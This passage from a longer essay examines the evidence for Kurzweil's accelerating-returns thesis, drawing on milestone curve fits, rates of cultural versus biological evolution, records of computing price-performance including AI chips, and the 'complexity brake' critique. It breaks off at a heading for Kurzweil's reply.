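The peak also moved when he updated the data, from about 1990 in the 2002 fit to around 2016 in the 2025 fit, three-quarters of the way from the Internet to AI. Kelly's objection to the singularity, that it moves forward with the observer, also applies to this peak.

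Other results are just as unstable. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Complexity* (2023), Modis expected AI to add somewhat less complexity than the Internet, but in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026), he expects it to add more. No milestone occurred between the two papers, and under his formula nobody can calculate AI's contribution until the next milestone occurs.

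His dates for early humans changed even more. The older set has *Homo sapiens* appearing 555,000 years ago, before the domestication of fire 325,000 years ago. The 2026 list puts fire first, at 700,000 years ago, and *Homo sapiens* at 300,000. The curve still fits very well, which suggests the fit depends little on whether the dates are right.

### Korotayev's hyperbola

Andrey Korotayev, of HSE University in Moscow, tested the shape of the curve in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018). Following Panov, he replaced the time to the next milestone with its inverse, the number of milestones per year. He then looked for the equation that best described the rate and found:

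y = C/(t* − t)

Here y is the number of milestones per year, t is the year, C is a constant, and t* is the year in which the rate would become infinite. This is hyperbolic growth. The fitted equations also allow the denominator to have an exponent, which came out very close to 1:

| Series | C | Exponent | t* | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil–Modis | 2.054 | 1.003 | 2029 | 0.9989 |
| Panov | 1.886 | 1.01 | 2027 | 0.9991 |

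An exponential curve fitted to the Kurzweil–Modis series accounts for only 28% of the variation (R² = 0.28). The growth that Kurzweil called exponential was therefore hyperbolic.

The close fit is much weaker evidence of acceleration than it looks. In the imaginary town, the interval after each event the chronicler kept is half the event's age, so the rate is 2 divided by the number of years ago. This matches Korotayev's equation exactly, with C equal to 2, t* at the chronicler's present and an R² of 1, even though nothing in the town ever accelerated. A value of C near 2 means only that each milestone is about twice as far from the end date as the next one.

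Two features of the data raise R². The rates span about eight powers of ten, so even large errors in individual intervals look small by comparison. The rate and the time remaining are also calculated from the same dates, so they aren't independent. The same number of dates picked uniformly at random on a logarithmic scale would typically give an R² of around 0.96. Merging nearby dates into clusters, as Modis did, raises R² further by removing the very short intervals that would scatter the points.

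A handful of recent milestones determine the singularity dates, while the billions of years of biological history have almost no influence. Moving t* from 2029 to 2000 changes the expected rate in the time of the Greek city-states by about 1%, but the rate in 1950 by 58%. Recent milestones are also the ones that compilers are most likely to overcount.

Korotayev had serious doubts about both lists, including their choice of milestones and their dating, and he says most historians share them. The agreement between the two equations persuaded him to take the lists seriously, but he doesn't expect the rate of change to become infinite. World population stopped following its own hyperbolic curve about half a century before 2026, when that curve would have reached infinity. He therefore thinks the singularity date indicates a turning point, and believes the slowdown in milestones began some decades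 before that date.

Taken literally, the Kurzweil–Modis equation implies about five milestones between 2000 and 2026, each as important as agriculture or the steam engine. Modis counts only one, which agrees with Korotayev's slowdown, but Modis already expected a slowdown when he made the count.

### A direction read into the past

Historians use the term "Whig history" for accounts that treat the past as progress towards the present. Fisher and Severini, of Georgetown University's government department, make a similar criticism of Kurzweil. They argue that his law began as a reflection on computer hardware and became "the intrinsic teleology of the universe". Teleology explains events by the goal they lead to. They note that Kurzweil writes of the "meaning" and "purpose" of technological change, and calls the Singularity humanity's "destiny".

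The choice of milestones supports the charge, because someone who traces only the ancestors of one outcome will find a path that leads to it. After the first mammals, every biological entry on Kurzweil's own chart belongs to the human line: primates, apes, hominids, upright walking and the genus *Homo*. Beetles, grasses and bacteria have also kept evolving, but the chart leaves those changes out. The technological entries end with the computer and the personal computer.

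The trend is also less steady than the straight line suggests. In the 2002 paper, Modis found that important events in the history of life came at a fairly constant rate for almost 800 million years, until about 20 million years ago. *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (Korotayev, 2024) describes a slowdown in cosmic evolution that began in the early universe and lasted billions of years. Modis's list omits most of this slowdown because it combines the Big Bang and the processes that followed it into a single milestone.

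However, a process can have a direction without having a goal. If each stage supplies a faster way of producing and keeping useful variations, change will speed up whether or not any outcome is destined. The charge of teleology therefore counts against Kurzweil's choice of evidence and his talk of destiny, but it doesn't refute his proposed mechanism. Researchers can test that mechanism without a list of milestones by measuring how fast genes, customs and tools change.

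## Whether culture and technology evolve faster than biology

Kurzweil's second premise gives a cause for the speedup: each stage brought a faster way to try variations and keep the useful ones.

### What one round involves

Genes, brains, cultures and engineers can all produce variations, select among them and keep some of the results. One pass through these steps is a round.

| Stage | What varies | What selects | What keeps the result | Length of one round |
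|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genes | DNA, through mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | Survival and breeding | Copies of the DNA in offspring | About 20 minutes for some bacteria, 20 years or more for humans |
| Learning in one brain | An animal's actions | Whether an action pays off | Memory, until the animal dies | Seconds to days |
| Culture | Skills, customs and objects | People's choice of what to copy | Teaching, imitation and writing | Hours to a generation |
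| Engineering | Designs | Calculation, tests and buyers | Drawings, code and working products | Minutes for a simulation, years for a new chip |

A brain learns in very short rounds, but what it learns is lost when it dies. Culture removes that limit by letting individuals learn from others, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* describes as a channel of inheritance. People can also accumulate innovations over many generations, an ability that Derex and Mesoudi's *Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures* describes as unique to humans.

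Some cultural variation is accidental. Nautilus' *Does Culture Really Evolve Like Organisms Do?* describes an experiment in which each participant resized a picture of a stone handaxe to match the previous participant's version. Small errors built up along the chain, and some handaxes became far larger than the original. Other cultural patterns may not need selection. Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021), in *Culture without copying or selection*, argue that a tradition can arise and last because many people independently change things in the same direction.

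The length of a round is only half of what determines the speed of a stage:

Change per year = rounds per year × change per round

The speed of evolution depends on how often each round of change happens and how much it improves things. A workshop that tests ten times as many designs progresses no faster if each test brings a tenth of the improvement. In *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, the anthropologist Charles Perreault (2012) gives two reasons to expect culture to evolve faster than genes. People can alter a tool with an aim in mind, whereas mutation is undirected, so each round may achieve more. They can also learn from anyone around them, without waiting for a new generation to be born, so rounds can be shorter.

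Generations have often become longer over the course of biological evolution. One human generation lasts as long as about half a million generations of a fast-dividing bacterium. If genetic evolution sped up on the way from bacteria to humans, shorter generations cannot be the reason.

### Arrowheads and animal bodies

Perreault collected 573 rates of change for artefacts, including arrowheads, pots, clay pipes and longhouses, most of them from North America. He compared them with 503 rates for the bodies of living and fossil animals. Each artefact rate describes a single dimension, such as the width of a stone point. He measured both groups in darwins:

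Rate in darwins = ln(x₂/x₁) / Δt

Here x₁ and x₂ are the average sizes at the start and end, and Δt is the time between them in millions of years. At one darwin, a size grows or shrinks by a factor of about 2.718 in a million years.

The artefacts averaged 4,709 darwins and the animals 3,187, but these averages mislead because measured rates fall as the interval gets longer. If a bird population's beaks grow by 2% one year and shrink back the next, the rate is nearly 20,000 darwins over the first year and zero over both. Perreault therefore fitted a line to each group, showing how its rate depends on the interval, and compared the two lines at equal intervals:

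| Interval | Animal bodies | Artefacts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 14,707 darwins (1.5% change) | 21,989 darwins (2.2% change) | 1.5 |
| 1,000 years | 61 darwins (6% change) | 349 darwins (42% change) | 5.7 |

The gap widens because animal bodies tend to stay near a workable size, while changes in artefacts accumulate. Perreault cautions that some short-term change in animals may be a direct response to living conditions, not a genetic change, which would make biological evolution look faster over short intervals than it is.

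The length of the interval also explains part of the apparent speedup in prehistory. On Perreault's fitted line, an interval ten times as long cuts the measured rate of cultural change to about a quarter. If archaeologists measure recent artefacts ten years apart and ancient ones a thousand years apart, the recent ones will seem to change about sixteen times as fast, even if the true rate stayed the same.

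Perreault then calculated change per generation, using 20 years for humans and leaving out the fossils. His equations imply that artefacts change roughly 35 to 40 times as much per human generation as animal bodies do per animal generation. Most of that difference arises because human generations are far longer than those of many of the animals. Culture lets people adapt about as quickly as short-lived species while keeping the advantages of a long life, such as a large brain and a long childhood.

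These results support the claim that culture changes faster than human genes. They are weaker evidence about progress, because a wider arrowhead is not necessarily a better one. They may also understate how fast culture can change. Archaeologists often cannot tell a sudden change of style from the arrival of a new people, so Perreault used only sequences from places with apparent continuity, which may leave out the fastest changes.

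### Pop songs, cars and finches

Ben Lambert and Armand Leroi of Imperial College London, with colleagues, compared modern culture with animals in 2020 and found that the two generally changed at similar rates. According to Scientific American's *Pop Culture’s Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution*, they used four collections:

- 17,094 songs from the American charts, 1960–2010
- 2,210 car models sold in the United States, 1950–2010
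- 2,203 American, Irish and English novels, 1840–1890
- 170,577 clinical articles from the *British Medical Journal*, 1960–2008

The researchers tracked traits such as loud guitars, engine power and the topics of novels, and compared them with traits in Darwin's finches, two species of moth and a snail.

This conflicts with Perreault's result less than it seems. Lambert's team chose animals that biologists had studied hoping to see evolution happen, and considered their rates of change close to the upper limit for biological evolution. Perreault objected in Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020) that these animals have generations of about a year, so the study does not show how culture compares with a species that breeds as slowly as humans. Leroi agreed that even the slowest-changing cultural objects evolve faster than human biology. But he defended the comparison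 with short-lived animals because a new song takes roughly a year to write, produce and release.

If Leroi is right about the length of a cultural round, the two studies together suggest that culture changes about as much in one round as moths or finches do in one generation. Culture would then evolve faster than human genes mostly because it goes through more rounds in the same time.

The studies also used different units. Cosmos reports that Lambert's team used haldanes, which measure change relative to the variation within a population. One haldane is a change of one standard deviation (a measure of spread) per generation. Suppose beak length has a standard deviation of 5% of its average, and song tempo has one of 20%. If both averages rise by 5%, beak length has changed by a full standard deviation and tempo by only a quarter of one, although the change in darwins is the same. Haldanes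 therefore make change look slower in varied collections, such as a pop chart.

Lambert's team attribute the slow change to selection by producers and buyers. Leroi argues that people like the familiar, so a style such as guitar rock goes out of fashion and comes back without the music changing much. Shorter rounds of selection do not speed up change much when selection keeps favoring similar results. *Five decades of US, UK, German and Dutch music charts* (2019) concludes that cultural processes are accelerating, but it studies how records move through the charts, which can speed up while the sound of hits changes slowly.

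Neither Perreault nor Lambert's team measured computers or phones. Leroi expects that computers would prove to be evolving very fast compared with organisms.

### A cubic inch of brain

Kurzweil's own comparison between biology and technology does include computers. The 2024 version compares brain growth of one cubic inch every 100,000 years with a doubling of computing price-performance every sixteen months. Both rates can be expressed in darwins. A 60-cubic-inch brain that gains one cubic inch in 100,000 years grows by 1.7%, a rate of about 0.17 darwins. A doubling every sixteen months is about 520,000 darwins, roughly three million times as fast.

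Some of that gap arises because the rates were measured over different lengths of time. Kurzweil's computing chart covers 84 years, and on Perreault's line for animals, a rate measured over that interval would typically be about 275 times as high as one measured over 100,000 years. After adjusting for this, computing would still be more than ten thousand times as fast.

The quantities still differ in kind, even with a common unit. Brain volume is an amount of tissue, while price-performance is work done per dollar. A closer match would be the work a brain does per calorie, but fossils don't preserve that. Brain volume also leaves out how well the brain is organised, and price-performance leaves out what the computer's programs can do.

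Kurzweil needs to show that brains made the next stage faster, and even a perfect match would show only that one product grew faster than another. Human brains reached about their present size at least 200,000 years ago, long before farming. Growth in brain size therefore cannot explain why technology sped up between the first farms and the first computers.

Culture and population are better candidates. *The cultural evolution of technology* argues that populations rather than individuals invent complex tools, through individual learning and selective copying. *Increasing Evolvability Considered as a Large-Scale Trend in Evolution* points out that innovations may become more frequent simply because there are more innovators. *Cultural Evolution as a Non-Stationary Stochastic Process* (2016) suggests adjusting time for how intensely people interact, which has increased with cities and fast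 communications. The modern pace of change would look much slower on that scale, although the adjustment would be very hard to make. More people and more contact mean more attempts per year, even if each attempt achieves no more than before.

Culture can speed up its own evolution. Writing, for example, made it easier to keep and combine ideas. *Game-Changing Innovations* proposes that some innovations cause abrupt shifts by changing how culture evolves. The stone-tool record contains long periods of little change broken by sudden bursts, but researchers have usually attributed the bursts to causes outside culture, such as a changing environment or new mental abilities.

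### Long waits in the history of life

Kurzweil's timings for biology mix the time before an event with the time the event lasted. They fall from billions of years for the first cells to hundreds of thousands for *Homo sapiens*. The Cambrian explosion lasted tens of millions of years, but it began more than three billion years after the first cells. *Homo sapiens* is a few hundred thousand years old, but it appeared more than half a billion years after the first animals.

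The first cells may have appeared quickly. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) cite evidence that life arose between 200 and 800 million years after Earth became habitable. They also examine five steps on the way to humans: life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The average gap between these steps is 840 million years, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest, whereas Kurzweil's figures shrink by a factor of thousands.

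The physicist Brandon Carter proposed an explanation for such long waits in 1983. Humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life of ten billion years, although Carter saw no connection between the pace of evolution and the life of a star. If intelligent life usually evolved much faster than stars age, humans should have appeared when the Earth was younger. If it usually takes far longer, most planets never produce it, and the few that do tend to do so late. Carter preferred the second explanation and concluded that the path to humans included at least one "hard step", which his later paper, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), defines as a step that is unlikely to happen in the time available.

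The chance of completing n equally hard steps by time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. Suppose thousands of people each have one hour to open two safes, one after the other, by guessing combinations, and nearly all of them fail. On average, the few who succeed spend 20 minutes on each safe and have 20 minutes left. This holds even if the second safe has ten times as many combinations as the first, because anyone who spent much longer on either safe ran out of time.

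On average, n hard steps divide the available time into n + 1 equal parts. Five hard steps in 5.5 billion habitable years would come about 900 million years apart, close to the gaps in the record. Under this model, each step makes the next one possible but does not make it come sooner. A speedup would not show up in the record anyway, because the expected gap would stay the same even if a step became ten times easier, as long as it was still hard.

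Mills and colleagues question whether the steps were hard at all. The main evidence that they were hard is that each seems to have happened only once, but other lineages that took the same step may have died out without leaving a trace. They cite a small group of amoebas that acquired its own photosynthetic structures about 100 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants did. Only three such species are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, palaeontologists would almost certainly not recognise them as a separate origin of photosynthetic structures. The first success may also have prevented later ones by occupying the available space or changing the environment.

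They attribute the delays mainly to conditions on Earth, especially oxygen levels. The atmosphere had almost no oxygen until about 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, which probably ruled out complex cells and animals. People need at least 53–59% of today's level to live somewhere permanently, and open fires need about 88%. Oxygen settled near its present level only about 400 million years ago, after 91% of Earth's history had passed.

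This account supports part of Kurzweil's premise, since photosynthetic organisms produced the oxygen that later stages needed. But the oxygen only removed an obstacle. It did not give evolution a quicker way to test variations, and it took about two billion years to build up. Life can also make a step harder to repeat, as when oxygen in the atmosphere destroyed the conditions in which life began. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, and their alternative works only if the rise of oxygen was likely.

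*Increasing Evolvability Considered as a Large-Scale Trend in Evolution* proposes more direct tests of acceleration. If evolution is speeding up, life should spread faster into empty territory and recover sooner from mass extinctions, and newer species should replace older ones sooner. The palaeontologists David Raup and Jack Sepkoski reported in 1982 that, outside mass extinctions, families of marine animals died out less often over time, which points against the last prediction. But a family can outlast many of its species, so their result does not settle how long species last.

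## Whether computing's rate of improvement is itself rising

Computers have a measurable speed and price, so they allow a sharper test of acceleration than milestones or arrowheads do. The test is whether each doubling of price-performance takes less time than the last, as Kurzweil claimed in 2001.

### Three records of the last century

Kurzweil based the claim on data on 49 calculators and computers. Before 1950 their doubling time was three years, and by 2001 it had fallen to one year. He also measures the speedup in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. The industry took ninety years to offer the first MIPS for $1,000, and by 2001, according to Kurzweil, it was adding another one every day.

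The database researcher Jim Gray (1999), in *What Next?*, found a similar pattern. He multiplied each machine's operations per second by the number of bits in an operation, then divided by the price of the system. He saw three growth curves:

- From 1890 to 1960, price-performance doubled every seven years.
- From 1955 to 1985, it doubled every 2.3 years.
- After 1985, it doubled every year.

The two records show the same direction and final pace but differ on the early decades. From 1910 to 1950, doubling every three years gives a gain of about 10,000 times, while doubling every seven years gives about 50 times. Gray also credits part of the yearly doubling to software, which he says improved by 40% a year while hardware improved by 60%. At 60% a year, hardware alone would double in about 18 months.

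In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus estimated how fast the price of computing power fell in each decade, starting with clerks calculating by hand. The table converts his rates into doubling times and compares them with Kurzweil's fitted curve.

| Period | Fall in price per year (logarithmic) | Doubling time, Nordhaus | Doubling time, Kurzweil's curve at mid-period |
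|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | Over a century | 49 months in 1900, 28 in 1945 |
| 1945–1955 | 45% | 18 months | 27 months |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | 20 months | 24 months |
| 1965–1975 | 36% | 23 months | 21 months |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | 39 months | 18 months |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 11 months | 16 months |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 14 months | 14 months |

The biggest change in the rate of improvement came around 1944, when electronics began to replace mechanical calculation. Earlier machines had improved so little on hand methods that in 1946 a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best electric calculator operator in four of five contests. Nordhaus warns of large errors in the data before 1945, but no plausible correction would remove a change this large.

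After 1945 the pattern is much less regular. Doubling times lengthened for three decades, dropped below a year and then lengthened again. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown of the 1960s and 1970s. Prices fell 64% a year after 1980, compared with 37% a year between 1945 and 1980, so improvement accelerated somewhat within the electronic era, mainly in a jump in the mid-1980s. His rates for 1945 to 2006 average out to a doubling time of about 18 months.

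### What a curve fit can establish

*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) provides the strongest statistical support for Kurzweil. The researchers studied storage, bandwidth and calculating speed, each with and without an adjustment for cost, giving six series. Five start in the nineteenth century. The researchers kept only the record-breaking machines, then compared four curves: a plain exponential, a hyperbolic curve, Kurzweil's double exponential and a piecewise exponential, which changes its growth rate once.

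The plain exponential failed in all six series. Nagy and colleagues ranked the other curves by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The piecewise curve beat the hyperbolic one in five of the six series, and the double exponential came third, but they considered the differences too small to settle which curve is right.

Rejecting the plain exponential shows that the growth rate changed, but Kurzweil's law requires the rate to keep rising. Suppose price-performance grew by 3% a year for fifty years and then by 45% a year for sixty. A single constant rate would fit this history badly, even though the rate rose only once. Nordhaus found a break of this kind, so a century of data can look superexponential even if doubling times do not keep shrinking.

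Nagy and colleagues warn that a fit to past data is an unreliable guide to the future. Their four curves lie close together over the years with data but diverge widely afterwards. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) reviewed 25 studies that extrapolate technology trends and found no generally accepted best method. Success depends on picking a suitable curve. A better test is to compare a curve published long ago with what happened next.

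### The 2001 curve against later figures

Kurzweil's fitted curve for the calculations per second that $1,000 buys allows such a test:

S = 10^[6 × 3.4^((Y − 1900)/100) − 11]

The exponent of 10 is 6 × 3.4^1.05 − 11 = 10.69 for 2005, and 6 × 3.4^1.23 − 11 = 16.03 for 2023. The difference is 5.34, so the curve predicts a gain of 10^5.34, or about 220,000 times, over those eighteen years. It also gives a doubling time for any year:

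Doubling time = 4.1 / 3.4^((Y − 1900)/100) years

By 2023 this comes to 0.91 years, or about eleven months.

The 11,200-fold gain in Kurzweil's 2024 book, equivalent to a doubling every sixteen months, is about one-twentieth of the predicted gain. The predicted curve reaches that level in early 2019, so by 2023 computing was about four years behind it.

The 2001 list contains famous machines from the whole twentieth century, including electromechanical calculators, while the 2024 chart shows the best price-performance achieved by programmable computers. The later chart also gives computations per single 2023 dollar, but this doesn't affect the ratio between two years. An unusually cheap machine at either end could change the gain several-fold, but could hardly account for a factor of 20.

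The 2024 book contains some evidence of milder acceleration. Kurzweil writes that a dollar buys about 1.6 trillion times as much computing as in 1959. Dividing this by the gain since 2005 leaves a gain of about 140 million times over the previous 46 years, or a doubling every twenty months. On his own figures, the doubling time fell from about twenty months to sixteen, compared with a fall from eighteen months to twelve on the curve. An error of a factor of four in the value for 2005 would remove the change.

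### AI chips and shorter numbers

More recent data cover the chips that train and run AI systems. According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, the performance that an average dollar bought grew by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, a doubling every 1.7 years. The uncertainty range is 1.4 to 2.3 years, so even the fastest estimate is much slower than the eleven-month doubling on Kurzweil's curve. Nvidia's GB300, on sale in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as the company's P100 was at launch in 2016, which also implies a doubling every 1.7 years.

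Price-performance hardly moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Measuring only the second half of the period would have shown a dramatic acceleration. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November 2026, still gives 49% a year.

These figures depend on how one counts an operation. A computer can store a number in 32 bits, or in 16, 8 or 4 with less precision. Halving the number of bits typically lets a chip perform about twice as many operations per second. Neural networks tolerate the loss of precision well, so AI developers benefit from the change. But a plain count of operations rises even if the underlying circuits have not improved. Epoch AI corrects for this by multiplying operations per second by the number of bits in each.

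Another way to correct for shorter numbers is to fix their length, as Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) does at 32 bits for graphics processing units (GPUs), the parallel chips that train most AI models. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that speed per chip at 16 bits grew by 36% a year, with a similar trend at 32 bits. Shorter number formats and circuits specialised for neural network arithmetic brought further gains.

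The gain from using shorter numbers is limited, because 32 bits can be halved only five times before reaching one. It could still account for a substantial part of recent progress. Kurzweil's 11,200-fold gain since 2005 amounts to 13.5 doublings. If three of them came from the move from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers, the other 10.5 would have taken about 21 months each, close to Epoch AI's figure.

Nvidia's high profit margins may hide some of the technical progress, which would help Kurzweil's case. Epoch AI values Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, including that margin, but values Google's at what Google pays its manufacturing partners. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e delivers about two and a half times as much computing per dollar as Nvidia's GB300.

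Extra spending has again brought less acceleration than Kurzweil's equations imply. Quarterly spending on AI chips rose about sixteenfold, from about $4 billion in early 2023 to about $60 billion in late 2025, based on the sum of Epoch AI's estimates. The effect on computing's rate of improvement may come later, since new chips take years to design.

### One human brain for $1,000

In 2001 Kurzweil used the curve to predict that $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of one human brain around 2023. He estimated that capacity as follows:

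100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections each × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

Kurzweil based his figures for the years after 2000 on the simple calculations of a neural network, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones. The spread of low-precision arithmetic supports the idea that neural networks can use simpler, cheaper calculations.

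The price prediction still failed. In Epoch AI's data, a dollar bought an average of 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in early 2023, so $1,000 bought about 7 × 10¹³ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, nearly 300 times too few. By the end of 2025, $1,000 bought an average of about 1.75 × 10¹⁴, still too few by a factor of more than 100. Even the TPU v6e, the most cost-effective chip in the data, fell short by a factor of 44 at 8 bits. It would have fallen short by a factor of five or six even if a calculation needed only a single bit.

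Kurzweil's later figures lead to a similar result. His curve starts at about 5 × 10¹⁰ calculations per second for $1,000 in 2005, and the 11,200-fold gain he reports brings that to about 5 × 10¹⁴ in 2023, or one thirty-seventh of his figure for a brain. At Epoch AI's pace, an average $1,000 of AI chips would reach that figure at 8-bit precision in about 2037. That estimate excludes the cost of servers and electricity, although chips sold at lower profit margins could bring the date forward.

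Machines of this capacity exist, but they cost more than predicted. Kurzweil writes that by 2023 a Google Cloud system could perform roughly 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, 1,300 times his estimate for a brain.

Kurzweil had argued that errors in the brain estimate would hardly matter, because a few more years of growth would make up for them. That defence depends on the doubling time. If the estimate is ten times too low, the predicted milestone arrives three years late at eleven months per doubling, but nearly six years late at 1.7 years per doubling. The number of calculations also does not determine what a machine can do, and Kurzweil called adequate hardware necessary but not sufficient for human-level ability.

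### How S-curves join into an exponential

In Kurzweil's account, each method levels off but the series of methods keeps growing exponentially. Suppose that each new method takes over T years after the last and has a ceiling q times as high. The doubling time of the whole series is then:

Doubling time = T / log₂ q

If a new method arrives every 15 years and raises the ceiling on price-performance a thousandfold, or about ten doublings, price-performance doubles every 1.5 years on average. If later methods raise the ceiling only a hundredfold, the doubling time lengthens to 2.3 years. Growth stays exponential only if the number of doublings from each method stays in proportion to the wait between methods, and it accelerates only if the improvements get bigger or the waits get shorter. S-curves don't guarantee either pattern, so the argument depends on the past record of new methods replacing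 old ones.

S-curves in that record are also hard to identify. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) cites research in which the levelling-off affected only one firm or did not last. Growth that fluctuates randomly around a plain exponential will contain stretches that look like S-curves, so an analyst who expects a chain of paradigms can find one in almost any noisy upward trend.

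Some limits are real, however, and computing has got past at least one of them. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, a survey by the AI research nonprofit MIRI, reports that processor clock speeds stopped growing exponentially in 2004. The number of transistors per chip kept rising, manufacturers used them to put several processors on one chip, and computations per dollar stayed on their exponential trend. The slowdown also proved wrong a projection in Kurzweil's 2005 book, which had used an industry forecast to extend the growth in clock speed to 2016.

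Memory has fared worse. Makers of DRAM, the main working memory of computers, quadrupled the capacity of a chip every three years for two decades. After 1998 they doubled it only every two years, and from 2006 to 2010 they doubled it only once. Hard drive prices rose for a time after floods in Thailand damaged factories in 2011. MIRI argues that Kurzweil uses "exponential" loosely, and so answered the critic Ilkka Tuomi as though Tuomi had called progress linear, when Tuomi had denied only that it was strictly exponential.

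### The sixth paradigm

Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuits to take over by 2019 as computing's sixth paradigm. He chose them because brains are organised in three dimensions and chips were flat. His candidates included carbon nanotubes and stacked silicon, and he also listed optical, DNA and quantum computing.

Only part of this has happened. AI chips now come with memory stacked in many layers beside the processor, but the transistors that do the arithmetic still lie mostly in a single layer. GPUs fit another part of Kurzweil's reasoning. He credited the brain's power to its many connections working at once, and a GPU also performs thousands of calculations in parallel. But GPUs are integrated circuits with a different design, so they still belong to his fifth paradigm. Rahman attributes the improvement in AI hardware to rising transistor counts and better manufacturing, as well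 as specialised design.

The fifth paradigm has therefore lasted longer than Kurzweil expected, and it was still delivering most of the gains when its successor was due. This doesn't refute the idea that replacements arrive in time, since computing has not yet had to do without the old method. But it makes GPUs poor evidence for a fifth replacement after the four of the last century. If any redesign counts as a new paradigm, only a complete stop in progress could count against the theory.

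A fair test would set the conditions in advance. The slowest decade since 1945 in Nordhaus's data had a doubling time of just over three years, and growth recovered afterwards. Two decades in a row at that pace, with no new technology taking over, would be strong evidence against a lasting exponential. The claim that the rate is rising is easier to refute, because Kurzweil's curve requires a doubling time of about nine months by 2035, half the average Nordhaus found for 1945 to 2006.

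### Technologies outside computing

Kurzweil's law covers all technology, but most technologies have no long record of price and performance, so Singh and colleagues used patents to estimate their rates of improvement. Among 30 technologies with measured rates, the faster-improving ones had patents that were central in the citation network, meaning that many chains of later inventions pass through them. Singh and colleagues used this relationship to estimate rates for 1,757 technologies, covering 97% of US patents granted from 1976 to 2015.

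| Technology | Estimated improvement per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Network management software | 229% | 4 months |
| Semiconductor devices | 43% | 1.6 years |
| Batteries and fuel cells | 13% | 5 years |
| Pharmaceuticals | 7% | 10 years |
| Oil and gas drilling | 6.5% | 11 years |
| Mechanical hair and wrinkle removal | 1.9% | 36 years |

More than 60% of the technologies improve by less than 12.5% a year. Only 201 improve faster than integrated circuits, and over half of those belong to computing and communications. These rates are estimates, and those for software are especially hard to check because hardly anyone has measured software performance over long periods. But the broad finding that computing improves exceptionally fast does not depend on individual rates.

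Singh and colleagues also describe each technology's rate as roughly constant over the long term. They take this from earlier studies and build it into their equation, so their results cannot be used to test it. Their description differs from Nagy's faster-than-exponential trends partly because the data cover different periods. Many of Nagy's series start before the break of the 1940s, whereas the patent data used by Singh and colleagues begin in 1976.

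The longest search for acceleration in a single technology concerns weapons. Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019), in *Discovering a Regularity*, collected data on more than 120 infantry weapons, from medieval longbows to modern assault rifles. No single property improved smoothly over eight centuries. The researchers therefore combined four properties into one measure:

Measure = constant × V² × D^2.35 × M^0.61 × R^0.39

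V is the projectile's speed, D the effective range, M the projectile's mass and R the rate of fire. The researchers fitted five curves, including Kurzweil's double exponential. A lower Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is better.

| Curve | BIC | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Plain exponential | −303 | 0.942 |
| Exponential of time cubed | −315 | 0.950 |
| Double exponential | −318 | 0.955 |
| Exponential of time squared | −326 | 0.955 |
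| Piecewise exponential, changing in 1832 | −334 | 0.961 |

The double exponential did better than the plain exponential but worse than two other curves. Kott and colleagues preferred the time-squared curve overall because it is simple and forecast later weapons slightly better. It has the same form as the solution that Kurzweil mislabelled as a double exponential in his 2001 essay. The piecewise curve had the best BIC. Its pace changes once, when percussion caps and new kinds of bullet appeared.

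These results are weak evidence for a law because the researchers chose the measure's exponents to make the combined number follow each curve as closely as possible, so some regularity was bound to appear. The formula above is the version fitted to the time-squared curve. The researchers leave open whether the number measures performance at all.

Even taken at face value, the trend is slow. The doubling time on the time-squared curve was about 180 years in 1300 and 36 years in 1700. In 2000, after eight centuries of acceleration, it was still about 23 years.

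## Whether new ideas get harder to find faster than tools improve

Computing can improve at a steady rate even if each doubling takes more work than the last. Kurzweil's fourth premise is that this extra work never slows progress, because tools improve faster than new problems get harder. Critics first disputed this with an argument about the brain, and economists have since tested it by counting researchers.

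### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves accepted that a singularity might happen one day, but not by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks their argument into steps:

1. Human-level AI needs better software as well as faster hardware.
2. That software requires a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a working copy of a brain, or an equivalent built from scratch.
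3. Progress towards all three is too slow and irregular to deliver any of them by 2045.

The third step depends on what Allen and Greaves call the complexity brake in *The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2011). As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. A computer's memory consists of billions of identical transistors, so an engineer who understands one understands them all. Allen and Greaves argue that evolution shaped each circuit in the brain separately, so understanding one helps much less with understanding the next.

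The economist Arnold Kling thinks the same is true of cancer and macroeconomics. He suggests in *The Complexity Brake* that some problems allow a lot of progress before complexity slows it. One of his readers objected that the world had looked hopelessly complex until Newton simplified it. Another replied that Newton had uncovered complexity nobody knew about.

Both readers have a point, and the argument provides no way to decide between them. Allen and Greaves describe how research feels to the people doing it, but they don't measure how fast the difficulty grows. AI Impacts similarly objects that slow progress and a distant goal are not enough to rule out a particular date.

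### Kurzweil's reply

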